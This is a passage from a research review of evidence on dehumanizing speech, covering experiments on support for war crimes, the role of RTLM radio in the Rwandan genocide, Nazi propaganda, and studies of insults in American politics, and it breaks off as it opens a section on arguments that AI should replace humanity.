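To better test causation, Landry and colleagues ran an experiment with 753 Americans. For ethical reasons, they tried to reduce dehumanization rather than increase it. They randomly assigned 341 participants to read a news article about Russian soldiers who had disobeyed orders to advance in Ukraine and regretted the invasion, and then to watch videos in which captured or serving soldiers spoke of their guilt. One said that they had "acted like Nazis". The other 412 participants saw neither the article nor the videos.

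The article and videos raised ratings of the soldiers' humanity (*d* = 0.48) and reduced support for Ukrainian war crimes against them, such as executing prisoners (*d* = 0.40). Support fell by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, a large drop for a few minutes of reading and watching.

The article and videos also reduced every kind of dislike that the researchers measured, so support for war crimes could have fallen because of less dehumanization or less dislike. Landry and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the total effect came through each possible intermediate cause. The largest estimated share came through dehumanization, with smaller shares through intense emotions and through thinking the soldiers unintelligent.

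As with Enock and Over's work on slurs, the overall effect is more certain than the explanation, because nobody randomized dehumanization separately from dislike. The researchers acknowledge that support for war crimes might have fallen first and then changed the humanity ratings. Taken at face value, the estimate for the route through general dislike also implies, strangely, that feeling warmer toward the soldiers increased support for war crimes. Such results often appear when measures overlap too much for a regression to separate them reliably.

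The material also gave people a reason to be lenient that has little to do with humanness, since a soldier who refuses orders and feels remorse deserves less punishment than one who doesn't. And the experiment only lowered dehumanization. Raising it might increase support for violence by a similar amount, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Violence for gain and violence as punishment

An earlier set of experiments seems to contradict this. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) distinguish harming people as a means to an end from harming them because they seem to deserve it. They argue that dehumanization should increase only the first kind of violence. Someone who profits from another person's suffering is better off not thinking about it, but someone seeking revenge wants a victim who can suffer and understand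 why.

They measured dehumanization by asking how capable someone was of making plans, feeling pain, loving and hating, rather than by using ape comparisons or insults. In their first experiment, with 187 people, those who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of sweatshop goods and animal testing (*r* = −.39 between perceived mind and approval). For murderers and enemy soldiers, perceived mind was unrelated to approval of executing or killing them (*r* = −.01). The second experiment asked 101 people about drone strikes. Those who saw less of a mind in Iraqi civilians approved more of strikes that killed civilians as a side effect, but this pattern did not appear for strikes that killed terrorists.

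The third experiment varied the description of the victim. Its 363 participants imagined they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read that he was John, a brown-haired 29-year-old who was ambitious and imaginative but insecure, and others read only that he was a man. Participants offered the money were more willing to hurt him if they had read only that he was a man (4.64 against 3.90 on a seven-point scale). When the motive was punishment, the description made no difference.

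That result fits the theory, but leaving out a man's name and hair color is a very weak form of dehumanization, and the experiment might be better described as a test of humanizing him. The difference between the two motives was also only marginally significant (*p* = .086), so this experiment alone doesn't establish that description matters for only one of them.

Two further experiments reversed the order, testing how imagining harm affects the way people see a victim. Participants who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for $10 then rated him as having less of a mind than participants who imagined no harm. When the stranger was evil and asleep, those who imagined pricking him as a punishment rated him as having more of a mind, perhaps because they needed to see a mind in the person they were punishing.

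Kteily, Bruneau and Katrina Fincher objected in a letter that dehumanization is more than overlooking mental capacities. Valdesolo, Graham and Rai (2018) answered in *Reply to Fincher et al* that the critics hadn't disputed the findings and that the narrow definition was deliberate.

 

The definitions explain much of the conflict. A person can believe that a terrorist makes plans, feels pain and hates, and still rate him as close to an ape. Landry and colleagues think that blatant dehumanization can motivate righteous violence because it makes the target seem depraved and incapable of change. Their surveys were mostly about hated enemies and criminals, where such a belief would matter, and they found a link to support for violence that Rai and colleagues' measure would probably have missed. It remains uncertain whether "less than human" describes that belief better than "irredeemably evil"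 does. Dehumanization predicted support for violence even after accounting for answers to separate questions about immorality, which is some evidence that it does.

Rai and colleagues' account is more useful for understanding language that expresses indifference. They suggest that when Nazis compared Jews to rats, they may have mainly reduced the German public's sympathy rather than increased officials' hatred. They didn't test this, but contemptuous language could plausibly do harm this way without making anyone want to attack. A phrase like "biological bootloader" might have a similar effect, but the Landry surveys didn't measure whether people would accept human deaths for the sake of something else.

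Neither group of researchers tested whether hearing a dehumanizing phrase makes people believe it. The correlations are based on views people already held, whatever their source. Americans' ratings of Arabs fell after a bombing, and their ratings of Russian soldiers rose after an article about remorse. Anyone who cites the .35 correlation as proof that dehumanizing talk leads to violence is therefore assuming that the talk changes how human the audience thinks the group is. Enock and Over looked for that change and mostly failed to find it.

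## Hate propaganda in the Rwandan genocide

People who warn against dehumanizing language usually cite Rwanda when they want evidence about actual killing rather than stated support for it. Between April and July 1994, Hutu soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority, while presenters on a popular radio station called Tutsis *inyenzi*, or cockroaches.

Members of the extremist Hutu Power movement founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which went on air in July 1993. Rwanda's Hutu-led government had been at war since 1990 with the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel army of Tutsi refugees. RTLM's music, gossip and call-in shows soon made it the most popular station in the country. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the president's plane. Extremists seized the government within days, and RTLM became their mouthpiece until the rebels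 won the war in July.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, describes how the presenters' language changed after the president's death. Before it, they used "inyenzi" for the rebels and sometimes for Tutsis in general. Afterwards they applied it increasingly to Tutsis, called for their extermination, and read out the names of particular people and the license plates of cars in which some were trying to escape.

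### Villages behind hills

In *Propaganda and Conflict*, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much of the violence RTLM caused. The station's founders had put its main transmitter on a mountain in a region where Hutu Power was already strong, so places that received RTLM might have been more violent anyway. He therefore compared villages within the same commune, a local district, and adjusted for distance from the transmitter, altitude and hilliness. The remaining differences in reception came mostly from whether a hill stood between a village and the transmitter, which shouldn't affect how willing the villagers were to kill.

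Software for radio engineers gave him the share of each village that the signal could reach. Nobody has reliable death counts for each village, so he measured participation by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted for violence during the genocide. His main equation is

$$\log(h_{ic}) = \beta r_{ic} + X_{ic}'\pi + \gamma_c + \varepsilon_{ic}$$

where *h* is the number of people prosecuted in village *i* of commune *c*, *r* is the share of the village with reception, *X* contains the geographical adjustments, γ is a baseline for the commune and ε is whatever remains unexplained. For all violence, the estimates of β ranged from 0.484 to 0.526. Because the equation uses logarithms, a village with full reception would have about 62 to 69 percent more prosecutions than a similar village with none ($e^{0.484} \approx 1.62$).

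But the signal reached only about a fifth of the average village, so the effect on the whole country was much smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM caused 9.9 percent of participation, or about 51,000 of the roughly 510,000 prosecutions. The share was 29 percent for militias and other organized killers, and 6.5 percent for civilians who acted outside these groups. Much of the militia violence seems to have spread from place to place. Reception in a militia member's own village accounts for about 6,000 of the extra prosecutions, and reception in nearby villages for about 16,000. Reception of the state's Radio Rwanda, which broadcast much milder propaganda, had no detectable effect, so radio reception alone doesn't explain the result.

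This is strong evidence that the broadcasts increased the killing, but it can't show which messages did so, because villages behind hills missed all of them. Listeners elsewhere heard Tutsis called cockroaches, but they also heard that the government wanted Tutsis dead, that it wouldn't punish killers or looters, and that Hutus who refused to join in would count as accomplices of the enemy. Yanagizawa-Drott quotes one killer who said that he and the others had cared only about their own comfort, meaning the sheet metal, cows and windows they could take. The promise of impunity mattered more to a man like that than thinking of Tutsis as insects.

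Danning, who was working for an American free-speech organization, doubts the estimate. He argues that reception in a village doesn't show whether its people listened, because they probably carried radios to work on the hillsides and gathered where the signal was good. One militia member used to listen on the roof of his shop and then tell the neighbors what he had heard. But if people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, the comparison would normally underestimate RTLM's effect.

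Danning also removed radio reception from Yanagizawa-Drott's model and tested how well it predicted prosecutions in villages he had not used to fit it. In random pairs of villages, the model's predictions correctly identified the one with more participation 64.4 percent of the time with the radio data and 64.5 percent without it. Hollie Nyseth Brehm, a sociologist Danning cites, found no significant link between reception and killing when she compared whole communes. Neither result rules out a modest effect. A real cause can add little to a prediction when many other factors matter, and comparing communes ignores the differences between neighboring villages that Yanagizawa-Drott's method relies on. But both results are good reasons to treat 10 percent as a rough estimate, and Danning accepts that the station probably had some effect.

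### What the perpetrators said

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus found little to support many writers' assumption that radio had a far larger effect. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, for example, had called radio there "akin to the voice of God".

Violence started at different times in different regions, and it did not consistently start first in the places that RTLM probably reached. Most of the killing happened in the first month, whereas the most extreme surviving broadcasts date from mid-May or later. The evidence about the timing of broadcasts is limited, because only four of the 34 broadcasts that Straus had transcripts for definitely come from that first month. He also looked for cases in which attackers went after people or places that RTLM had just named. The international tribunal that convicted two of the station's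 executives listed about ten, mostly around the capital.

In 2002 Straus surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons. About 85 percent of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said someone had recruited them in person, usually an official, a prominent resident or a group of violent men. Those who said radio had incited them tended to have been more violent and to have led others, but they may have listened to RTLM because they were already extremists. Prisoners have reasons to lie about their motives, but blaming the radio would have been a convenient excuse, so their denials are somewhat more believable.

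Straus concludes that the effects of radio were "marginal and conditional". This is closer to Yanagizawa-Drott's result than it first appears, because a man recruited by his neighbor could honestly say that radio had nothing to do with it, even if the neighbor was acting on a broadcast. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* also noted in 2011 that an estimate of the radio's effect can't disprove Straus's main claim, that broadcasts mattered only in a wider context of violence.

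Straus studied the months of the genocide but not the nine months of broadcasting before it. The Dangerous Speech Project, a group that studies how speech contributes to violence, quotes a tribunal witness who said RTLM had set out "to spread petrol throughout the country little by little". The dates of the 1994 broadcasts can't be used to test that claim, but the comparison between villages can, at least in principle, because a hill that blocked the signal in May 1994 had also blocked it the previous autumn.

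### Whether dehumanization comes first

Some people heard the broadcasts and refused to kill. In an article that The Society Pages quotes, the sociologist Aliza Luft and her co-author Daniel Solomon point out that some Hutus saved Tutsis and others killed for a time and then stopped. The same propaganda was on the air throughout, so it can't explain these differences by itself.

In a 2019 essay for the Social Science Research Council, Luft argues that dehumanization is more often a result of taking part in genocide than a reason for joining in. In her account, people's decisions about whether to participate depend on how much money they have, whom the extremists want them to kill, how close those extremists are and what local leaders signal. Many killers vomited, shook or had nightmares the first few times they killed. Their horror faded as they continued, and Luft thinks their view of the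 victims changed with it. Propaganda helped them adapt by presenting the killing as morally right.

If she is right, violence may have produced some of the dehumanizing beliefs that Landry and colleagues found in their wartime surveys. The experimental evidence for this is mixed. Rai and colleagues' results for harm done for money fit the idea, but Brennan's don't. Killers' memories can't resolve this either, because few people could say exactly when they stopped seeing a neighbor as a person.

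Luft also suggests that propaganda can change behavior without changing beliefs. After the genocide, the psychologist Betsy Levy Paluck had some Rwandans listen to a radio soap opera about a couple from different ethnic groups who start a peaceful revolution against leaders spreading hate. Others heard one about health. The first drama didn't persuade its listeners, but they thought other people believed its message, and they changed their behavior. Hate radio could work in the same way. A Hutu who found the word "inyenzi" disgusting might still conclude that everyone around him accepted it, and keep quiet. The broadcasts would then make violence seem acceptable without persuading him that Tutsis were less than human.

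Propaganda can also backfire. Luft cites research by Maja Adena and colleagues, which found that antisemitic radio broadcasts in Nazi Germany increased hostile acts against Jews in places with a history of antisemitism and reduced them in places without one.

### Words for minds in Nazi propaganda

In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere tested whether propagandists had portrayed Jews as mindless before the Holocaust. They collected 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda in English translation, extracted the passages about Jews (about 57,000 words), and used software to count how often these passages contained any of 326 words for mental states. The list separates words for *agency*, such as "plan" and "think", from words for *experience*, such as "hurt" and "enjoy". They compared the months before July 1941, when German forces began the indiscriminate murder of Jewish civilians,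 with the months after.

Experience words became rarer in the years before July 1941, which fits the theory that propaganda weakened sympathy by ignoring the victims' capacity to suffer. Agency words showed no clear trend before that date but became more common afterwards. The words that increased included "plans", "infernal", "evil" and "sadistic", as well as words about threats. During the genocide, propagandists increasingly attributed intelligence and malice to Jews, and Over uses this combination to argue against the standard theory of dehumanization.

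The changes were small. Experience words declined by roughly two-thirds of a percentage point over almost fourteen years, and only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyze. The researchers also counted the same words in passages that were not about Jews. Experience words became more common there before 1941, so the decline seems specific to writing about Jews. Agency words jumped almost as much in the other passages (0.45 percentage points against 0.47), so that change does not seem specific to Jews. Part of it probably reflects how Nazis wrote about everything once they were fighting the Soviet Union. The evidence for malevolent agency therefore depends more on which words increased than on how many there were.

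Landry, Orr and Mere call their results suggestive. They speculate that the later propaganda helped reassure executioners traumatized by shooting civilians that their victims were guilty. This would fit Luft's view that some dehumanization comes after the killing has begun.

### Cockroaches and threats

Susan Benesch, who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, uses the term "dangerous speech" for any expression that can increase the risk that its audience will condone or commit violence against another group. She defines it by risk because people can rarely know whether speech caused a particular act. Her criteria are the message, the speaker, the audience, the context and the medium. RTLM was highly dangerous by all five. Its presenters called for killing with the government's backing, their listeners were frightened by a war, and most Rwandans got their news only from radio. The same words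 from an obscure speaker in a peaceful country would be much less dangerous.

The Dangerous Speech Project says that only an inflammatory message and a susceptible audience are always necessary for speech to be dangerous, since even an anonymous leaflet can be. It calls the final judgment an educated guess. Benesch got the idea from similarities in what leaders had said before major outbreaks of violence. Looking only at those speeches can't show how often similar ones aren't followed by violence, so the criteria are better for deciding what to watch than for predicting an attack.

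The Dangerous Speech Project lists dehumanization as one of the common features, or "hallmarks", of dangerous speech. Another is "accusation in a mirror", in which a speaker tells his own people that their intended victims are planning to attack them. According to the project, comparing people to vermin can make violence seem acceptable, while the claim of a mortal threat makes it seem "not just acceptable, but necessary".

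Calling people cockroaches may remove a reason not to kill them, but a threat to survival gives a reason to do it. Most people see nothing wrong with killing a cockroach, yet they don't go from house to house looking for them. The threat can also persuade people who regard the enemy as fully human, since nearly everyone accepts killing in self-defense. It may even sway people who doubt the threat is real because, as Danning notes, someone in the middle of a war may think it too risky to ignore a warning that could be true. Owen (2021), in *'A Terrible War of Defence'*, observes that researchers have focused on how dehumanization weakens moral restraints, which may be why threats have received less attention.

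RTLM's presenters relied heavily on claims that Hutus were under threat. Yanagizawa-Drott cites Mary Kimani, who analyzed taped broadcasts and found that the most common inflammatory statements were reports of rebel atrocities, accusations that Tutsis were involved in the war or a conspiracy, and claims that the rebels wanted control over Hutus. The station described killing Tutsis as self-defense. Perpetrators told Straus that their motives included wartime fear, as well as coercion, revenge and greed.

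Even "inyenzi" ("cockroach") was partly a threat, because RTLM used the same word for armed rebels. A man who heard it applied to his neighbor could take it to mean that she was vermin, that she was helping an enemy army, or both. Benesch doesn't sharply separate these meanings. In The Markup's *The Alarming Rise of Dangerous Speech* (2023), she explains the power of "cockroach" by saying, "It's all about threat and fear." The argument that threats matter more than dehumanization is plausible, but neither Yanagizawa-Drott's method nor Straus's interviews can measure the two effects separately.

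### From genocide to peacetime

People often apply the lesson of Rwanda to countries at peace. After US congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords was shot in January 2011, Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide* found thousands of search results that mentioned her with Rwanda and radio. Benesch (2022), in *Incendiary Speech That Spurs Violence is Rising in US*, identifies several of the hallmarks of such speech in American far-right rhetoric, including claims that opponents endanger children.

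Similar words can have different effects in different conditions. Straus attributes the speed of the genocide to a civil war that resumed after an assassination, a state able to mobilize people in every locality, and a long history of sorting citizens by ethnicity. The 10 percent estimate is a share of the violence under those conditions, so it cannot be used to calculate the effect of an insult in a country without them. Yanagizawa-Drott leaves open whether such propaganda would have an effect elsewhere. Within Rwanda, he found a weaker effect in communes where more Hutu heads of household had some primary schooling.

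Some of the ways RTLM may have worked don't require a war. A broadcast can encourage a few people already inclined to violence, and it can make everyone else think that their neighbors agree with it. In peacetime, these effects seem more likely to lead to silence, harassment or an isolated attack than to mass killing. People also have more opportunity to respond, and Luft urges those of similar standing to the speaker to object publicly. But she warns that violence doesn't require dehumanizing language, so its absence doesn't guarantee safety.

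Benesch's criteria are more useful than any number from Rwanda for analyzing arguments about posthuman futures. Calling humanity a "biological bootloader" belittles it without claiming that an enemy threatens the listeners. A warning that AI developers may get everyone killed describes a mortal threat, even if it contains no insult and the speaker sincerely believes it.

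## How listeners and targets respond to dehumanizing speech in American politics

Someone who hears a politician call immigrants vermin may come to think worse of immigrants, as readers did of the invented parties in Enock and Over's experiments. The listener may also decide the politician is cruel, brave, or both. Most of the experiments on how listeners judge the speaker come from American politics, and nearly all use insults milder than "vermin".

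In *Dehumanization of the Opposition in Political Campaigns*, Cassese (2020) found that images from the 2016 presidential race likened Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton to animals and machines. Surveys also found that voters dehumanized the opposing candidate and the opposing party's members, both subtly and blatantly. But Cassese didn't test whether voters trust people who dehumanize their opponents.

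### Authentic but cold

*Tell It Like It Is* (Rosenblum, Schroeder and Gino, 2019) came closer to testing trust. Its pilot survey and nine experiments, with 4,956 participants in total, examined how people judge speakers who use politically incorrect language, such as "illegals" for undocumented immigrants. Such language is milder than dehumanization because it doesn't liken anyone to an animal or a machine. The researchers also distinguish it from hate speech, which they define as a deliberate attack on a group, since a person can use an outdated label out of ignorance.

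In the first experiment, 415 adults read a statement by an imaginary senator. In one version, the senator praised immigrants as hard workers who add to the country's diversity. In another, the senator warned that "foreigners from third world countries" might take jobs from "real Americans". Participants thought the senator who gave the warning was less warm but less easily influenced by other people, which was the researchers' main measure of authenticity.

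Those two statements express different opinions, so readers may have been reacting to the opinion rather than the wording. The second experiment, with 305 people, changed only the label for a group. On seven-point scales, participants rated senators who used the politically incorrect label as less warm (3.60, against 4.31 for those who used the polite one) and less easily influenced (3.77, against 4.46). Competence ratings were about the same for both labels.

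"Authentic" here means only that the senator ignores what other people want, and such a senator may still be dishonest. The first experiment therefore also asked whether the senator seemed honest and had good judgment. Conservatives trusted the politically incorrect senator more than the polite one (*d* = 0.56) and were more willing to vote for or donate to him. Liberals trusted him somewhat less (*d* = 0.25) and were less willing to support him.

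The detailed figures for liberals and conservatives warrant some caution. Several averages reported for the second experiment are identical to those for the first, and the same averages appear for both authenticity and warmth, which must be a mistake. The second experiment's statistical tests indicate that ideology changed the effect on authenticity but not clearly the effect on warmth. Harvard University also revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding research misconduct in four papers other than *Tell It Like It Is*. She denies the misconduct.

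Conservatives' reactions to blunt speech depend on its target. In the fourth experiment, some speakers called poor white people "white trash", and the pattern reversed among conservatives who sympathized with the group. People seem to find an insult candid when it targets strangers but cold when it targets someone they care about. This makes it hard to predict reactions to a phrase like "biological bootloader", which belittles a group that includes every listener.

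Listeners may also be wrong to take bluntness as a sign of firm convictions. In the last experiment, pairs of people held real political debates, and the researchers told one member of each pair to use either politically correct or politically incorrect language. Their partners thought the politically correct debaters were easier to persuade than the politically incorrect ones, but the two kinds of debater reported being persuaded to a similar degree.

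Rosenblum and colleagues asked 100 people how listeners would judge them for using polite labels. While 62 percent correctly expected to seem warmer, only 22 percent foresaw that they would also seem less authentic. A speaker who chooses careful words to win trust may not realize that some listeners will think those words are calculated.

### Backlash against the attacker

Calling an opponent names seems to backfire more clearly. *New study indicates that name-calling in politics tends to backfire* (Staloch, 2023) describes an experiment in which Aaron Dusso and Sydnee Perkins gave 2,016 Americans news stories about fictional candidates. In some stories, a candidate called an opponent "heartless" or "crooked". Participants generally rated the attacker lower for this, but they didn't rate the opponent lower.

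Reactions differed by party, though. Democrats rated candidates of either party lower for name-calling, while Republicans did so only for Democrats. A Republican candidate speaking mainly to Republicans would therefore have lost little by using the insult. The target's reputation may have survived because the experiment involved a single insult from a rival with an obvious motive, whereas Enock and Over's participants read seven slurs from ordinary voters.

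In *The Bullying Pulpit*, Schumacher-Rutherford and Muddiman asked whether insulted listeners want to silence the speaker. In 2018, they showed 371 Americans an 800-word campus speech on criminal justice reform by someone from the party they opposed. The civil version acknowledged the other side's good intentions. The second called the other side's members idiots, with partisan insults such as "snowflake Democrats" and "spineless Republicans", and the third called them villains and traitors.

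Both insulting versions made readers more inclined to think the speaker's whole party was deliberately harming the country. The increase was about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Readers who thought so were less supportive of the speaker's right to speak.

The insults had a tiny effect on support for the speaker's free speech rights. Each extra point of suspicion was associated with a 0.16-point drop in support, which averaged 4.37 out of 5, so the insults would have lowered support by about 0.05 points by raising suspicion. The link between suspicion and support is only a correlation. The more robust result is that people blamed the speaker's party for one unnamed speaker's insults.

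Schumacher-Rutherford and Muddiman expected "traitor" to do more damage than "idiot", because people can correct a fool but have to defeat a traitor. The two insults had almost the same effect. Speakers who want to keep the other side's goodwill may not gain much by mocking people's intelligence instead of accusing them of evil.

*Experiments reveal the psychological cost of insulting political rhetoric* (Petrova, 2026) reports on three experiments by Marcos Dono and colleagues, one with 310 people in Spain and two with 309 and 380 Americans. Participants read a politician's speech that was either moderate or full of blame, personal insults and attacks on institutions such as the press. The hostile speech made people feel that their core values were under threat, whether or not they shared the politician's ideology.

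Supporters who felt threatened did not necessarily trust the politician less. They may have felt threatened by the opponents the speech described, as the politician presumably intended. The effect on tolerance was also inconsistent. In Spain, the hostile speech made people less willing to grant free speech to the political group they disliked most. In the United States, it did so only among people satisfied with how democracy works.

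None of these experiments used language that clearly denied anyone's humanity. *The cost of dehumanization* (Ghosn and Bayram, 2025) tested such language on a nationally representative sample of Americans. It examined what happens when politicians dehumanize a foreign adversary and later ask the public to support cooperating with it. The earlier rhetoric made the public more resistant to cooperation, which gives leaders a reason to avoid such rhetoric if they want to bargain with the adversary later. People may have come to believe what the politician said about the adversary, or they may have distrusted a politician who changed position so abruptly.

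### Permission to express prejudice

Listeners also learn from a speech, and from the reaction to it, what other people will tolerate. In *The Trump Effect* (2020), Newman, Merolla and colleagues tested this during the 2016 Republican primaries. They first measured prejudice against Latinos by asking 1,287 Americans how well words such as "lazy" and "violent" described most Hispanics. They contacted the same people again three days later, and 997 read one of six versions of a news article about the election.

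The control version discussed Jeb Bush, Hillary Clinton and campaign finance. Three versions quoted Trump's claim that Mexican immigrants were bringing drugs and crime and that "they're rapists". One of these added nothing to the quote, another added that leaders of both parties had stayed silent about such remarks, and the third added that those leaders had condemned the remarks. Of the remaining two versions, one mentioned immigration without Trump and the other mentioned Trump without immigration, to check whether either topic had an effect by itself.

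Participants then read about Darren, a manager at an accounting firm who dislikes an intern named Miguel and keeps throwing away his lunch because it is "greasy". They rated Darren's behavior from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable). In the control group, prejudice made no difference. The most prejudiced quarter rated it 1.46 on average, and the least prejudiced quarter rated it 1.50.

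Among people who read that party leaders had stayed silent, the predicted chance of calling Darren's behavior completely acceptable was 16 percentage points higher for someone at the top of the prejudice scale than for someone at the bottom. The predicted chance of calling it neither good nor bad was 25 points higher. Newman and colleagues note that the 16-point difference is 160 times the effect in the control group, but that ratio means little because the control group's effect was almost zero.

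Participants also had what they thought was a chance to hurt someone. The survey asked for feedback on its project leader, "Juan Ramirez". After the version about silent leaders, the most prejudiced participants were a predicted 67 percentage points less likely than the least prejudiced to rate his work "very good". Again, this was the only version in which the effect of prejudice clearly differed from its effect in the control group.

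Newman and colleagues call this an "emboldening effect" and attribute it to a change in perceived norms, meaning people's sense of what others consider acceptable. If Trump's remarks had instead persuaded readers that Latinos were dangerous, people who started with little prejudice should also have become more tolerant of Darren, but they didn't. The paragraph about party leaders gave readers no new information about Latinos, only that people in authority had let the remarks pass. The prejudiced readers apparently already held their opinions but kept them to themselves until they thought they could express them safely.

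The results for condemnation by party leaders support this explanation, although condemnation worked less well than the researchers had hoped. It suppressed the effect of prejudice only among people who said they adjust their behavior to fit in, whom psychologists call high self-monitors. If the article was changing readers' sense of the norm, these are the people who should respond. Prejudiced people who cared less about fitting in still tended to tolerate Darren's behavior.

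Newman and colleagues inferred the change in norms because they didn't measure prejudice a second time or ask participants what they thought other Americans found acceptable. The difference between quoting Trump alone and also mentioning the leaders' silence was large but not statistically significant. Mentioning Trump's name without his remarks had about the same effect as quoting him, probably because most people already knew what he had said about immigrants.

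Trump's remarks accused immigrants of crimes but didn't deny their humanity, so speech can license prejudice without dehumanizing anyone.

Jardina and Piston (2023), in *Trickle-down racism*, measured dehumanization more directly by asking 600 white Americans to rate Black people on the ape-to-human scale a few weeks before the 2016 election and again shortly after it. Trump's supporters gave lower ratings after he won, while his opponents gave higher ones. Ratings of white people didn't change, so supporters hadn't become harsher about everyone.

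Supporters might have adopted a view they thought Trump held, or they might have felt freer to admit a view they already had. Jardina and Piston say their data can't distinguish these explanations. Their study also covers a whole campaign and its result, so it can't isolate the effect of any one remark. Newman and colleagues' experiment makes the second explanation more plausible, as does the radio drama in Rwanda that changed listeners' behavior without changing their beliefs. But hearing a trusted leader for years may change beliefs in a way that reading one article doesn't. The higher ratings from Trump's opponents suggest that when some listeners dislike a speaker, they move, or claim to move, away from that speaker's views.

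### The people described

Nour Kteily and Emile Bruneau studied the people politicians were talking about during the same primaries. In *Backlash* (2017), they first found that Americans who blatantly dehumanized Mexican immigrants and Muslims were more likely to support Trump and aggressive policies against both groups. They then surveyed Latinos and Muslims living in the United States.

Both groups felt heavily dehumanized. Those who felt most dehumanized were more hostile and more supportive of violent rather than nonviolent collective action. Muslims who felt dehumanized were also less willing to help the authorities with counterterrorism. Kteily and Bruneau warn that dehumanization may be self-fulfilling. If politicians treat Muslims as a threat and some Muslims respond by refusing to cooperate with the police, the politicians can cite the refusal as evidence that they were right.

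This cycle is plausible, but the two surveys of Latinos and Muslims each measured everything at one time. People who were already angry at American society may have been quicker to conclude that it saw them as less than human. Discrimination at work or by the police could also make someone feel dehumanized and become hostile, even if they had paid little attention to any speech. And a Muslim who thinks officials regard Muslims as subhuman may refuse to report a neighbor out of fear of what officials will do to him, which would reflect a fairly reasonable loss of trust more than hostility.

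People who feel dehumanized usually feel disliked too. Landry et al. (2020) tried to separate the two and concluded that feeling dehumanized provokes more hostility than feeling disliked. This matters for speakers because many people can tolerate an opponent who dislikes them but find it harder to negotiate with one who seems to think their interests don't count.

### Correcting exaggerated beliefs

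Democrats and Republicans often feel dehumanized by each other, and they overestimate how much it happens. In a nationally representative survey by Samantha Moore-Berg and colleagues, people thought the other party dehumanized them 186 percent more than it did. According to PsyPost's *Both Democrats and Republicans think the opposite party has stronger negative feelings* (2021), those who felt more dehumanized cared less about fair politics.

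Partisans seem prone to this mistake in general. *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts*, by Lees and Cikara, reports seven experiments and a survey, with 4,282 participants, in which people consistently overestimated how negatively the other side viewed their side's actions. Seeing the other side's real answers made partisans less likely to think their opponents were deliberately obstructive.

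Landry, Schooler and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Explicit Blatant Dehumanization by Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions*, applied this method to dehumanization in three experiments with 4,154 American partisans. They explained the ape-to-human scale to some participants and told them that Democrats and Republicans each rate the other party as more human than that party expects. The other participants read nothing. Everyone then rated the opposing party.

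In the first experiment, with 1,107 people, the correction moderately reduced dehumanization (*d* = 0.40). It also made people more comfortable with having a doctor or a child's teacher from the other party. It slightly reduced what the researchers call anti-democratic spite, such as wanting to hurt the other party even if doing so harms the country (*d* = 0.13). However, the researchers removed people who misunderstood the correction and had no equivalent test for people who read nothing, so the two groups may have differed in how attentive they were.

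The second experiment, with 920 people, fixed this problem. Dehumanization fell about as much as before, but the gain in comfort with members of the other party was smaller and no longer quite statistically significant, and spite did not change significantly. In the third experiment, the reduction in dehumanization was still present a week later.

Correcting these beliefs therefore reliably raises people's ratings of how human the other party is, but the evidence that it makes them less hostile is mixed. Even the change in ratings may be partly artificial, because participants had just read an explanation of the scale and a message about how much people exaggerate dehumanization, and could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for. They had also learned from the message that rating the other party as apes was less common than they had thought. Some may have raised their ratings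 to match everyone else's, which would be a change in perceived norms like the one Newman and colleagues describe.

The second experiment also tested telling people that the other party liked them more than they thought. Compared with the correction about dehumanization, this reduced dehumanization less but dislike more, and it made people at least as comfortable with members of the other party. For ordinary partisans, reassurance about being liked may be as useful as reassurance about being seen as human.

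Correcting people's beliefs about how another group sees them also requires that those beliefs be mistaken. In an earlier experiment, Kteily and colleagues reduced Americans' dehumanization of Muslims with an article suggesting that Muslims in the Middle East recognized Americans' humanity. When other researchers tried this approach, it failed to reduce dehumanization in four of five studies. Landry and colleagues suggest that it may work poorly when people dehumanize the other group little to begin with, or when their beliefs about the other group are accurate. Kteily and Bruneau's surveys suggest that Latinos and Muslims had good grounds for feeling dehumanized in 2016. Telling them otherwise would have been misleading, and a speaker who did so might have lost their trust for good reason.

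Public objections could help in such cases. In Newman and colleagues' experiment, condemnation restrained only some prejudiced listeners, but it might also show the people described that not everyone shares the speaker's view. None of these studies tested this possibility.

### Who gains trust and who loses it

The table combines these findings. Its second column is partly inference, because most of the experiments used insults that fall short of dehumanization, and several measured support or warmth instead of trust. None reported separate results for undecided listeners, so that row uses whole-sample averages.

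| Audience | Likely effect on trust in the speaker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's allies | Often unchanged or higher, especially if they have little sympathy for the group. Some allies object: Democrats marked down their own candidates for name-calling. | Experiments on politically incorrect labels and name-calling |
| The undecided | Probably lower overall. The speaker seems colder, although some listeners find bluntness sincere. | Indirect, from averages that include committed partisans |
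| The people described | Lower, and the distrust can spread to the speaker's whole party. Some may become hostile or stop cooperating. | Experiments on partisan insults; surveys of Latinos and Muslims who felt dehumanized |

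## Arguments that AI should replace humanity, and how people hear them

Successionists, who would let AI take humanity's place, are talking about everyone, including themselves. When a politician insults immigrants, by contrast, most voters can tell themselves the insult is about somebody else. The best-known clash between a successionist and a listener happened at a birthday party.

### The quarrel between Larry Page and Elon Musk

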